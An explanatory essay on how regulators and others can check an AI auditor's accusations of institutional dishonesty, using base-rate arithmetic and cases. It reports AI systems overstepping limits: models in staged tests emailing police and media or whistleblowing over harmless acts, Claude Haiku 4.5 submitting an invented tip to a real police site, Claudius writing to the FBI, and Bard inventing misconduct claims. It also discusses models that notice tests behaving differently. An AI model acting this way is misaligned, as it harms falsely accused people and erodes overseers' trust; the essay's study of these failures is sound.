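# How outsiders can verify an AI auditor's accusations of institutional dishonesty

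## What an AI auditor's accusation claims, and what an outsider has to check

An AI auditor is an AI system that examines an institution's records or conduct and reports on them. Some are assigned to audit. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe audit departments that use AI agents to test controls continuously, on all records rather than samples. Other AI systems come across something suspicious while doing different work. Either kind may report that the institution has lied or concealed something. An outsider, such as a regulator, court, journalist or member of the public, then has to decide whether to believe the report. The outsider controls neither the institution nor the AI, while the accused institution may have trained the AI, written its instructions or run it on its own computers.

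In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a safety report stating that one of its products passed an emergency-shutdown test in all 40 runs. Some weeks later, an AI system inside the company is sorting test records for the next release and finds internal log entries for 43 runs of the same test, including three failures. It writes a finding that the published report omits the three failed runs and that the omission is deliberate, and it attaches the three entries. The company answers that its report is accurate. A regulator has both statements but has seen only those three log entries.

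### How a language model comes to write a finding

An AI auditor uses a language model to read and write. The model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given all the text so far. It picks one fragment, adds it to the end and repeats.

Training determines how the model computes those probabilities. The developer first adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, until it predicts large quantities of existing text well, and then adjusts them further so that it behaves as the developer wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model and its tests, lists training material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also describes a later stage of training towards a written statement of values. The model will normally not have been trained on an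 outside company's logs, but its training determines how readily it makes an accusation when it finds a discrepancy in them.

An AI auditor's findings also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it sees any task. The same logs can produce a finding if the prompt asks for every discrepancy, but none if it asks only for confirmed violations. Outsiders usually cannot see the prompt. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic lets the businesses that deploy them change many default behaviours and keep the system prompt confidential. Claude should then admit that a confidential prompt exists, and should not lie about it, but need not disclose its contents. A regulator who questions the auditor directly may therefore learn little more than that it has confidential instructions.

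The model receives the records as text. Either someone supplies documents, or the model uses tools by writing a command, which other software runs before returning the result. In the shutdown case, the model might search the logs for the name of the test and compare the matching lines with the published safety report. If the search tool returns only the first hundred lines, the finding is based only on those lines, regardless of what appears later in the logs.

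The model then generates the finding, including its citations, by the same process as all its other text. It may copy a log entry's number correctly or invent one. When Anthropic's staff tried early versions of Claude Opus 5, their complaints included confident claims without support, sometimes based on data the model had fabricated. The model also usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so a second run on the same logs may produce a different finding.

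### Who controls the auditor and the records

An outsider has to ask who controlled each of these inputs. The answer depends on how the auditor got access to the records, which usually happens in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | Training | Instructions | Hosting | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's AI reads records that the institution supplies | An AI developer, normally unconnected with the institution | The outsider | The outsider or its supplier | The institution, which chooses what to hand over |
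| The institution's own AI reports on it | Usually an outside AI developer, though the institution may train the model further | The institution | The institution or its supplier | The institution, though the AI may meet records that nobody selected for it |
| An AI developer's model accuses that developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Suppose the regulator runs its own model on logs that the company sends. The company can't influence the model's instructions, but it can send 40 entries instead of 43, and no model can find a failure recorded only in the missing three. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how few components the auditor shares with the system it audits, and how hard it would be to alter the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit gets a 0 overall if a regulator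 appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the audited party's own model on that party's own account of itself.

In the shutdown case as told above, an institution's own AI reports on it. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should train the systems they already use for ordinary work to report misconduct through set channels, because those systems will have access to evidence of it, for example in file systems and staff messages. But the company still writes the instructions and owns the channel, which the essay concedes it could sabotage. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), which argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, adopts Jubb's definition, under which a disclosure must get onto the public record and go to an external body that could put the wrong right. A report that stays inside the company, such as one to the compliance department,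 does neither. Not all developers welcome whistleblowing by their models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and advises against deployments that combine powerful tools with apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

An AI developer that uses its own model as the auditor controls everything in the table. Anthropic has done something close to this at least twice. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview access to internal Slack discussions and a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. That section covers whether Opus 4.7 behaves as its developer intends. Mythos Preview judged the section a fair summary, but added that staff had assembled it under time pressure and had wanted longer to resolve some open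 questions. In July Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the corresponding section for Claude Opus 5. It reported no misrepresentation but found two main shortfalls: the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them.

That last point resembles the shutdown case because the internal records contained figures and the text meant for the public was weaker. But neither review accused Anthropic of dishonesty, and an outsider can check only part of either. Anthropic printed the main prompt for the July review, so anyone can see that it asked the model about material misrepresentations and omitted concerns, and that it requested a publishable summary without competitively sensitive information. Anthropic has not published the Slack channels, the draft, or the exact wording of a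 further note in which it asked the model to avoid reading discussion of earlier reviews.

A more independent AI auditor tends to have less access. The regulator's model is independent but receives only what the company sends, while the company's own model may have access to everything, but on terms the company sets.

### Five claims in one accusation

The finding in the shutdown case reads like a single claim. To accept it as it stands, the regulator has to accept five:

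1. The records claim: the logs are authentic, and complete enough to support what the auditor draws from them.
2. The run claim: the stated model read those logs under the stated instructions.
3. The stability claim: the result would hold if somebody ran the audit again.
4. The inference claim: the alleged facts follow from the logs. The company ran the published test three more times, the product failed, and the safety report leaves this out.
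5. The dishonesty claim: those facts amount to dishonesty, and not to a mistake or a defensible choice about what to include.

Each of the five claims can be false even if the others are true. A regulator who gave each claim a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give the whole accusation a probability of about 0.59 (0.9⁵). The charge against the company depends only on the records, inference and dishonesty claims. The run and stability claims matter to the extent that the regulator relies on the model for the other three, and they matter much less once someone has read the logs without relying on the model.

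Authentic records may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a checking service whose operator recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the tool might not have read them in full. For 74 of those, the tool had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its upper limit. A digital fingerprint of such a file is genuine, but it is evidence only about the first part of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the reading finished, what population the record came from, and what its makers excluded and why. In the shutdown case, the missing part could help either side. The log export might stop just before an entry attributing the failures to a loose cable on the test bench, or just before a fourth failure.

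The run claim is easy to overlook because the finding already names a model. But a developer produces many versions of a model during training, and they behave differently. One defect that Mythos 5 reported in Anthropic's draft was inconsistent references to which version was meant. An accused company has an obvious interest in replying that the finding came from another version, or from a prompt written to provoke it, and sometimes that will be true.

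Repeating the audit tests only the stability claim. A model that misreads a log format will misread it every time, and a related model may do the same. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

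For the inference claim, *AIs as Whistleblowers* has an example that closely resembles the shutdown case. An AI monitor notices that somebody has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the comment "remove flaky tests" (flaky tests pass or fail erratically even when what they test hasn't changed). This looks like concealment. The monitor then finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that a ticket documents the flakiness, and that better tests have replaced the old ones. According to the essay, it should then file no report. An accusation of concealment would have been false even though the monitor's first observation was accurate.

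Publication rules can also provide an innocent explanation for an omission. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) rests largely on evidence up to 20 August of that year, when the company finished the main draft. Anthropic also showed the report's redacted text to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. If the three shutdown failures happened after the safety report's declared cutoff, the report omits them without anyone having hidden them.

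### When an omission is dishonest

Institutional dishonesty has three elements. The institution makes a statement to outsiders that is false or misleading by omission. The people responsible for the statement know that it is false or misleading, or intend it to be. And the matter is important to those misled, meaning that the truth could have changed what they believed or did.

The company's statement about its 40 runs may be literally true, but it misleads if readers assume there were no other runs, as most would. The law may allow a company to say nothing about its results but not to publish a reassuring, incomplete account of them. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from September 2026, reports that United States law puts AI developers under no broad duty to disclose alarming behaviour in their models, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the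 consumer-protection regulator, can pursue a company suspected of misrepresenting the safety of its systems by concealing known dangers. Statements can also be misleading to different degrees. In the April review, Mythos Preview noted that some summary points were "milder" than the detailed passages under them but still judged the section fair, though a reader who stopped at the summary might disagree.

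Knowledge is the hardest element to establish from test logs. The engineer who logged the failures may never have met the person who wrote the safety report. The three entries prove that somebody recorded three failures, but not that the report's author knew about them, so the word "deliberate" in the finding goes beyond the evidence attached to it. Other records can help show what someone knew. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes a hypothetical assistant that reviews three earlier sessions and finds that the same user asked it to leave a known test failure out of an incident report, to soften a system card's language about dangerous behaviour, and to prepare talking points for an external audit that contradict the company's internal data. Any one of these requests might have an innocent explanation. Together they are fairly strong evidence of what the user knew and wanted, though not yet of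 what the company's directors knew or wanted.

How much the omission matters depends on the product and the reader. A buyer of industrial machinery would want to know that an emergency shutdown failed in three of 43 runs, or about 7 percent. If the loose cable caused all three failures, the omission is untidy but probably harmless.

### Who bears the cost of each error

A false accusation harms the company and, even more, the few people whose names are on the safety report. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that careers could be wrongly ended, that colleagues could plant evidence to damage one another, and that reviewers could miss true reports among too many false ones. How often AI auditors make false accusations has to be measured. The falsely accused at least know they have been harmed, and they have the documents and the motive to contest the accusation.

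If the auditor reads the logs and misses an offence, the people harmed are those standing near the machine when the shutdown fails. They do not know that there was an audit, so they cannot complain about it. False alarms will therefore be overrepresented among the known errors of AI auditors, because most missed offences are never discovered.

An auditor's silence leaves outsiders about as uncertain as they were, but a false clean report, assuring them that the safety report matches the logs, gives the regulator a reason to close the file and the buyer a reason to skip its own test. It also puts an honest competitor that published its failures at a disadvantage. The audited company benefits, so an institution with influence over its auditor has more use for silence and clean reports than for accusations.

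A clean report is also harder to check than an accusation, because it doesn't point to particular entries that an outsider can demand to see. The outsider has to rely almost entirely on the run claim and the completeness of the records. In the July review, Mythos 5 "found no claims that misrepresented the internal findings it checked", but the published text doesn't list those findings.

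## How often AI systems accuse wrongly

Suppose the regulator in the shutdown case knows only that an AI auditor has accused the company. The weight the accusation deserves then depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of institutions that are dishonest in the way alleged. The detection rate is the share of dishonest institutions that the auditor accuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest ones that it accuses. Together they determine the auditor's precision, the share of its accusations that are correct. Precision can be low even when the auditor seems accurate.

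### How the base rate changes the answer

Take 1,000 institutions, of which 2 percent, or 20, are dishonest. An auditor with a detection rate of 90 percent accuses 18 of those 20. If its false alarm rate is 5 percent, it also accuses 49 of the 980 honest institutions. That makes 67 accusations, of which 18, or about 27 percent, are correct. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

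precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The next table keeps the same auditor and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True accusations per 1,000 institutions | False accusations per 1,000 institutions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

An accusation from this auditor multiplies the odds of dishonesty by d/f, which here is 18. At a base rate of 2 percent, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 18 to 49. The base rate depends on how the institution came to the auditor's attention. For a regulator that audits only companies with a record of complaints, it may be near the bottom of the table. For an AI system that comes across suspicious records during ordinary work, it is probably nearer the top, since nobody chose its employer on suspicion.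 The true base rate is usually unknown, so an outsider does better to try several values than to rely on one.

When dishonesty is rare, lowering the false alarm rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate does. In the 2 percent example, perfect detection would raise precision only from 27 to 29 percent, while cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 65 percent. For nine accusations in ten to be correct, the auditor could accuse only 2 of the 980 honest institutions, a false alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the auditor on roughly 1,500 honest cases without a single false accusation.

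These rates are per institution, but a test may well report them per document. Even an auditor that raises only one false alarm in every 1,000 innocent documents has a 63 percent chance of accusing an honest company at least once if it reads 1,000 of that company's documents and its errors are independent. The audit departments that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, which test all records continuously, would soon face this problem.

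The auditor's clean reports look very accurate largely because most institutions are honest. In the example, it leaves 933 institutions unaccused, and only two of those are dishonest, so 99.8 percent of its clean reports are correct. An auditor that cleared every institution without examining any would be correct 98 percent of the time.

### Staged tests of whistleblowing

Researchers have measured some of these rates by placing models in invented organisations. The best-known example is a case study in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source tool for testing AI models. The model under test, here the AI auditor, interacts with a second model that plays the people and software around it, and a third model scores the transcript.

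The researchers gave each model a routine job, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, and buried signs of wrongdoing in a large set of notes and emails. They set ordinary goals, such as protecting shareholders' interests or patients' wellbeing, and avoided instructions that pointed towards reporting, such as ensuring regulatory compliance. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, they picked out four factors that seemed to matter and tested the effect of varying each one across several leading models of the time.

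| Factor | What the researchers varied | Effect on whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Whether the model acted on its own towards a goal or assisted a user | Substantial. Assistants usually told the user and left it there |
| Leadership | Whether the organisation's leaders took part in the wrongdoing | Substantial. Models went to outside authorities only when leaders were clearly implicated |
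| Narrative cues | Whether the files held lines such as a warning that the drug regulator must not find out | Measurable only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| Wrongdoing | Whether the organisation had done anything wrong at all | Substantial, but reporting did not stop when the act was harmless |

The rates behind these results include only the most blatant cases, which the scoring model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for whistleblowing. They would exclude a mistaken accusation that was mildly worded.

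The last row of the table is the most relevant to false alarms. In one scenario, the model discovered that its company was dumping clean water into the ocean. According to the files, the water was safe, but they also included messages about keeping the practice "under wraps" because of how it might look. Models still sometimes tried to blow the whistle, though less often than when the harm was real. They also did so over a company that put sugar in candy. Anthropic thinks this supports the idea that the models were partly playing a role, because a story about a company with a secret seems to need a character who exposes it.

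Some suspicion was reasonable. A company that was dumping something worse might also write that the water was clean, so an inspector who read those messages would be right to ask for a sample. But the models went further than asking. The scenario also tests a difficult kind of honest institution, one whose staff write as if they were hiding something. Most honest institutions presumably give an auditor less to misread, so the rate of false accusations is probably higher in this scenario than among honest institutions in general. The scenario's rate is the relevant one for a company like the one in the shutdown case, if an engineer there has told a colleague to keep quiet about a loose cable.

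Aditya and Gerson tested newer models and used an easier innocent case. They asked a model to improve an email seeking investment for an invented company. Among the company's files was a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 disclosed this in the email in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the troubling content with mundane material, the rate fell to zero. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed anything when given the original files.

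The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it sets only an upper limit on the true rate. With no false alarms in 100 honest cases, that limit would be about 3 percent, and an auditor with that rate would still falsely accuse about 29 of 980 honest institutions. The clean-water and legal-review results are compatible, because models may rarely accuse when nothing looks wrong and still accuse fairly often when something innocent looks bad.

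In some of the runs where Kimi did not disclose the surveillance, its written reasoning identified it as a serious problem but concluded that disclosure was a decision for management. Disclosure also varied with the recipient of the email. With the same content, Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board, 23 percent when writing to a regulator and 11 percent when writing to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company influenced the model's decision, as well as the ethics of surveillance.

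The 23 percent detection rate comes from one model in one scenario, and few companies send funding pitches to their regulator. Still, a rate that low would make the absence of an accusation much weaker evidence of honesty. In the example of 1,000 institutions, an auditor that detected 23 percent of the dishonest ones instead of 90 percent would miss about 15 of the 20. A clean report would then lower the probability that an institution was dishonest only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent.

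A model's false alarm rate also depends on its instructions and tools. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model locking users out of systems and emailing the media and police in bulk. This happened in tests that combined flagrant wrongdoing, access to a command line and a system prompt telling the model to take initiative. The card warns that such a system could err if users give it incomplete or misleading information. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, added that the behaviour was not possible in normal use and appeared only with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. A false alarm rate measured under one system prompt may therefore be badly wrong under another.

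### False reports to real authorities

In October 2026 it came to light that a model's false report had reached a real police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. One of these forms was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect anonymous tips about unsolved killings.

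*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the police site, it filled in the tip form. It left the name and contact fields empty and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (The Business Times). The model had seen nobody, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content for a form and was not trying to deceive anyone.

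The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted the tip on the night of 18 July. (PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) gives the date as 28 July.) The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH. The tip went into a spam folder and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

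The Philadelphia tip shows that a model can send an authority a fluent first-person report with no evidence behind it, merely because there was a form to fill in. The tip accused no institution, its quoted text names no person, and the model had no records about the killing to misread. The calculation with 1,000 institutions assumes that every false accusation is against an honest institution whose records the auditor has examined and misjudged. Reports like the tip would be in addition to those, and their number would depend on how many forms AI systems fill in.

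Going by the July 18 date, the developer took more than two months to notice, and the police learned of the tip only because the developer told them. An agency cannot estimate how many such reports are false if it does not know which ones came from machines. The spam folder offers little reassurance, since the police did not explain why the tip landed there, and the same filter could discard true machine reports as well. The department's ordinary procedure is a better safeguard and a sensible way to treat a source with a precision of 27 percent. A spokesman told PhillyVoice that a tip is "a lead to assess — not an established fact" and that staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up.

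In another incident, an AI system drew an absurd conclusion from a real fact. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending-machine business in an Anthropic experiment. After ten days without a sale, Claudius decided to close the business, then noticed that the business was still paying a $2 fee. It wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", but the people supervising the experiment stopped the message. In the terms used for the shutdown case, the records claim was true but the inference claim was false, so someone who checked only whether the fee was real would have missed the error.

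### When people checked what the machine had flagged

Researchers can also measure precision directly, by having qualified people check a machine's findings. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI research papers. They limited it to mistakes with a verifiable answer, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts reviewed 316 of its findings and confirmed 263 as mistakes, a precision of 83 percent.

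That 83 percent is much better than 27 percent, but there are two reasons not to expect it from an AI auditor that alleges dishonesty. First, small mistakes are common in research papers. The checker found several in an average paper, which puts it near the favourable end of the table. Second, an expert can confirm that a formula is wrong without establishing what its author knew, but an accusation of dishonesty must also show knowledge or intent. The 83 percent is therefore at most a guide to the factual half of an accusation, which in the shutdown case would be the discrepancy between 40 runs and 43.

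In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a rule-based program, not a language model, that looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so that someone who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have hidden wages. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and about 93 percent of them were wrong.

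A precision of 7 percent is worse than any in the table, and a low base rate only partly explains it. MiDAS had in effect no separate test for intent. In many cases two sets of figures did disagree, but MiDAS added the accusation of dishonesty by default. Even in cases in which an employee had taken some part, 44 percent of the findings were wrong, according to official figures. The employees may have trusted the computer's flag, or they may have had the same thin evidence.

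Petri's scoring models had a milder version of this fault. They sometimes labelled a transcript as misaligned behaviour even where their written criteria ruled that out, apparently to flag something they had noticed. Anthropic found that adding weaker labels, such as one for transcripts that warrant attention, sometimes improved the scoring. The evidence is anecdotal, but such labels are easy to add, and an AI auditor could have them too. If the auditor in the shutdown case can choose "unexplained discrepancy" as well as "deliberate omission", it can report the three missing runs without accusing anyone of lying.

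### Why staged tests may not predict real rates

The Petri results can't go straight into the precision formula. The researchers decided how many of their invented organisations had done wrong, so the scenarios contain no information about the base rate. They also made the evidence easy to find and fairly clear, which real offenders try to avoid, so detection rates in the field may be lower. The false alarm rate could be lower too, because ordinary honest companies look less suspicious than the one in the clean water scenario, or it could be higher, because an auditor reads far more of their documents.

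In Petri's simulations, a model played the user, and its messages sometimes included leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" In those cases, the test measured obedience more than judgement. The researchers only partly corrected this. Some transcripts also contained signs that the conversation was simulated, including messages with dates too old for a live conversation. Anthropic concedes on its Alignment Science Blog that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones.

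Models increasingly notice such signs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, measurements of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5, which is a few months older. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card does not estimate the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot correct a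 false alarm rate measured in staged tests for the effect.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that reasoned a great deal about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that a staged test is more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often any one of them will err. Petri's makers likewise consider its scores informative in relative terms but rarely in absolute ones.

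Aditya and Gerson provide some evidence that suspecting a test can have little effect on a model's behavior. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. But fewer than 10 percent of the runs contained such a remark, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

The surest way to learn an auditor's error rates would be to investigate a random sample of the institutions it has accused and another of those it has not. In the example, a regulator could investigate all 67 accused institutions and learn the auditor's precision exactly, provided that its investigations reached the truth. Missed offences are much harder to count because only 2 of the 933 unaccused institutions are dishonest. A random sample of 100 would most likely include neither, and the regulator could easily conclude that the auditor never misses an offence.

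## Checking the evidence without trusting the AI

The regulator in the shutdown case needs the auditor's error rates only if it plans to rely on the auditor's word. If the regulator obtains a genuine log and sees three failed runs, it no longer matters much whether the tip came from a language model, an angry engineer or an anonymous letter.

When an AI auditor writes a finding, it both locates evidence and judges what the evidence shows. For example, it might point to three entries in a particular log that are missing from the safety report and call the omission deliberate. An outsider can use the AI to locate the entries and disregard its judgment about intent.

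This changes how much harm a false alarm does. In the example of 1,000 institutions, a regulator that treated the auditor as a judge would punish 49 honest companies. One that treated it as a finder would open 67 files to catch 18 offenders, or between three and four files per offender. The mistakes would take up staff time but not damage reputations, as long as the accusations stayed private until somebody had checked them. Michigan's unemployment agency skipped that check when it treated the mismatched figures a program had flagged as findings of fraud.

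Outsiders can check an AI auditor's accusation by looking up the records it cites. This is little help when the auditor stays silent or reports no wrongdoing, because it then cites no records to look up. Even an honest auditor decides which records to leave out, and outsiders never hear about those.

### What it takes to check a finding

Some parts of a finding are much easier to check than others. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

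| What the check takes | Who can do it | Parts of the shutdown case |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from public data | Anyone | The safety report gives 40 runs and no failures. Three failures in 43 runs would be 7 percent |
| Comparing with records that banks, registries, customers or suppliers hold | Anyone, if the register is public. Otherwise mostly regulators and courts | The number of runs, if the company rented its test bench and the owner billed for each run |
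| Reading internal records, after establishing that they are authentic | Whoever can get access | The three failed runs, any repair ticket for a loose cable, and the report's cutoff date |
| Judging intent or importance | Anyone can form a view, but no record settles it | Whether the report's author left the failures out on purpose, and whether a buyer would have cared |

Recomputing published figures takes little effort, but it tests only whether they agree with each other, so a company that invents its data carefully will pass. A supplier's records are stronger evidence because the company can't edit them, although they may measure something slightly different. For example, an invoice from the owner of a test bench might list every booked session, including one in which nobody ran a test.

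The shutdown accusation's central claim, that three runs failed, rests on the company's internal records, so a good finder would look for evidence of the same events outside the company. An invoice for a new cable, dated the day after the last failure, would support the company's innocent explanation, and the regulator could confirm the invoice with the shop that sold the cable.

The word "deliberate" belongs in the bottom row. Courts have their own rules for inferring intent, but no lookup will confirm it.

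### The Bard submission

In 2023 an Australian Senate inquiry examined the consulting industry after a tax scandal at PwC. Four accounting academics wanted the inquiry to recommend splitting up the largest firms and regulating them more tightly. One of them, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, used Google's chatbot Bard to look for examples of misconduct, and the group put Bard's answers into its submissions as case studies. Cyber Daily's *Researchers apologise to big 4 consultancy firms for false AI-based accusations* (2023) reports that an academic found the KPMG cases after only a week of using Bard.

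ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, lists the main allegations. *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023), from the trade site Consultancy.com.au, gives several of the facts that disproved them.

| Allegation | The facts |
|---|---|
| KPMG was complicit in wage theft at the 7-Eleven chain, and several partners resigned | KPMG's only work for 7-Eleven was a data-integration project. No partner lost a job over it |
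| KPMG audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial-planning scandal | KPMG never audited the bank |
| Deloitte was involved in a financial-planning scandal at the bank NAB | There was no such Deloitte scandal |
| The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing Deloitte over its audits | Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and the liquidators were not suing it |
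| Deloitte audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie | Grant Thornton audited it |
| Deloitte was auditing the bank Westpac at the time of a scandal | Deloitte never audited Westpac |

Most of these allegations needed only the easiest kind of check. A listed company's annual report includes a signed statement from its auditor, so anyone could have settled the Westpac claim in a few minutes, and accounting professors would have known where to look. The Probuild allegation was a little easier to get wrong because Deloitte had worked on the collapse. A hurried checker who searched for both names would have found plenty of apparent support.

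The submissions openly cited Bard, so readers could see where the text came from, but the citation was no evidence that the text was true. The academics had relied on Bard's judgment, or at best had used it to find material that nobody then checked.

The inquiry published the material under parliamentary privilege, so the firms could not sue for defamation and could only ask for a correction. Deloitte's general counsel wrote to the committee rebutting the claims one by one, and KPMG's chief executive complained that nobody had checked the facts thoroughly. Guthrie took responsibility and apologised, and his co-authors submitted a revised version that blamed the errors on his use of Bard. The inquiry's chair, Senator Richard Colbeck, called the episode a reminder to "check your sources". Guthrie still maintained that the group's recommendations were sound, which may be true, but these case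 studies could no longer support them.

The accused firms provided the evidence that disproved the accusations, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. But outsiders can assess a denial the same way they assess an accusation. If Deloitte had lied about the audit, Westpac's annual reports would show it. KPMG's account of its work for 7-Eleven is harder to check, because outsiders would need KPMG's own files or confirmation from 7-Eleven.

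### The Data Colada spreadsheet

Three business-school professors, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, examine published research on their blog, Data Colada. In 2021 they sent Harvard Business School a report alleging fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied honesty. Their evidence shows how much an outsider can check without trusting the accuser, although no AI was involved. Poets & Quants (2025) reports that Gino maintains she has never falsified or fabricated data.

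*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) sets out the evidence on one experiment from a 2012 paper. In the experiment, 101 participants solved puzzles for money and then claimed their earnings and expenses on a form. Some signed an honesty pledge at the top of the form, some at the bottom, and a control group signed nothing. According to the 2012 paper, signing at the top cut the share who exaggerated their score from 79 percent to 37 percent.

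The data had been on a public website since 2020. The spreadsheet appeared to be sorted by group and then by participant number, but eight rows were duplicates or out of sequence. The bloggers knew of no way to sort the data that would produce this order. Those eight rows also showed a very large effect in the direction the paper predicted.

The bloggers then looked inside the spreadsheet file. An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, one of which, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If somebody types formulas down a column and later moves row 7 to row 12, Excel still calculates the moved formula between those of rows 6 and 8, so the list keeps traces of the row's old position. Row 70 held participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain it came between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 of the control group. The number 7 fits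 between 3 and 10, so it looks as though somebody moved that participant out of the control group by hand.

However, Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* explains that Excel may reorder CalcChain to calculate more efficiently, so the list is not a strict record of edits. The argument is convincing mainly because two separate clues, the participant numbers and the calculation order, point to the same moves. Uri and colleagues also reported what did not fit: one of the moved rows had stayed within its own group, which could not have changed the results, and they could not explain every oddity in the list. They posted their data and code, so a reader who distrusted them could repeat the analysis.

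For another of the four papers, the bloggers inferred from the public file alone how somebody had altered the data. Participants had rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a networking event made them feel. In one group, suspiciously few people had given the lowest rating, 1, on all seven questions, and suspiciously many had answered with all 2s or all 3s. Harvard's investigators later compared the public file with the one in Gino's account on the survey platform. Simmons (2024) reports in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that 76 participants in that group had all 1s in the account's file but all 2s or all 3s in the public one, as the bloggers' inference had predicted.

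But a public spreadsheet can't show who moved the rows. To link the changes in the 2012 experiment to Gino, the bloggers relied on her being the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data. Harvard's forensic expert later had access to her emails and laptop. In *Metadata Falsificada*, Simonsohn (2026) recounts the expert's timeline, in which Gino saved a clean copy of the data on a Saturday evening in July 2010 and sent her co-authors results from an altered copy less than 22 hours later. The altered copy had three extra participants and many changed values. This evidence comes much closer to identifying who changed the data, but it comes from internal records and an expert hired by one side.

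### How the Gino case ended

Harvard placed Gino on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in May 2025. According to the news report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Harvard Revokes Tenure of Business School Professor Francesca Gino* (2025), no Harvard professor was known to have lost tenure since the 1940s. Data Colada confirms that all four papers were retracted.

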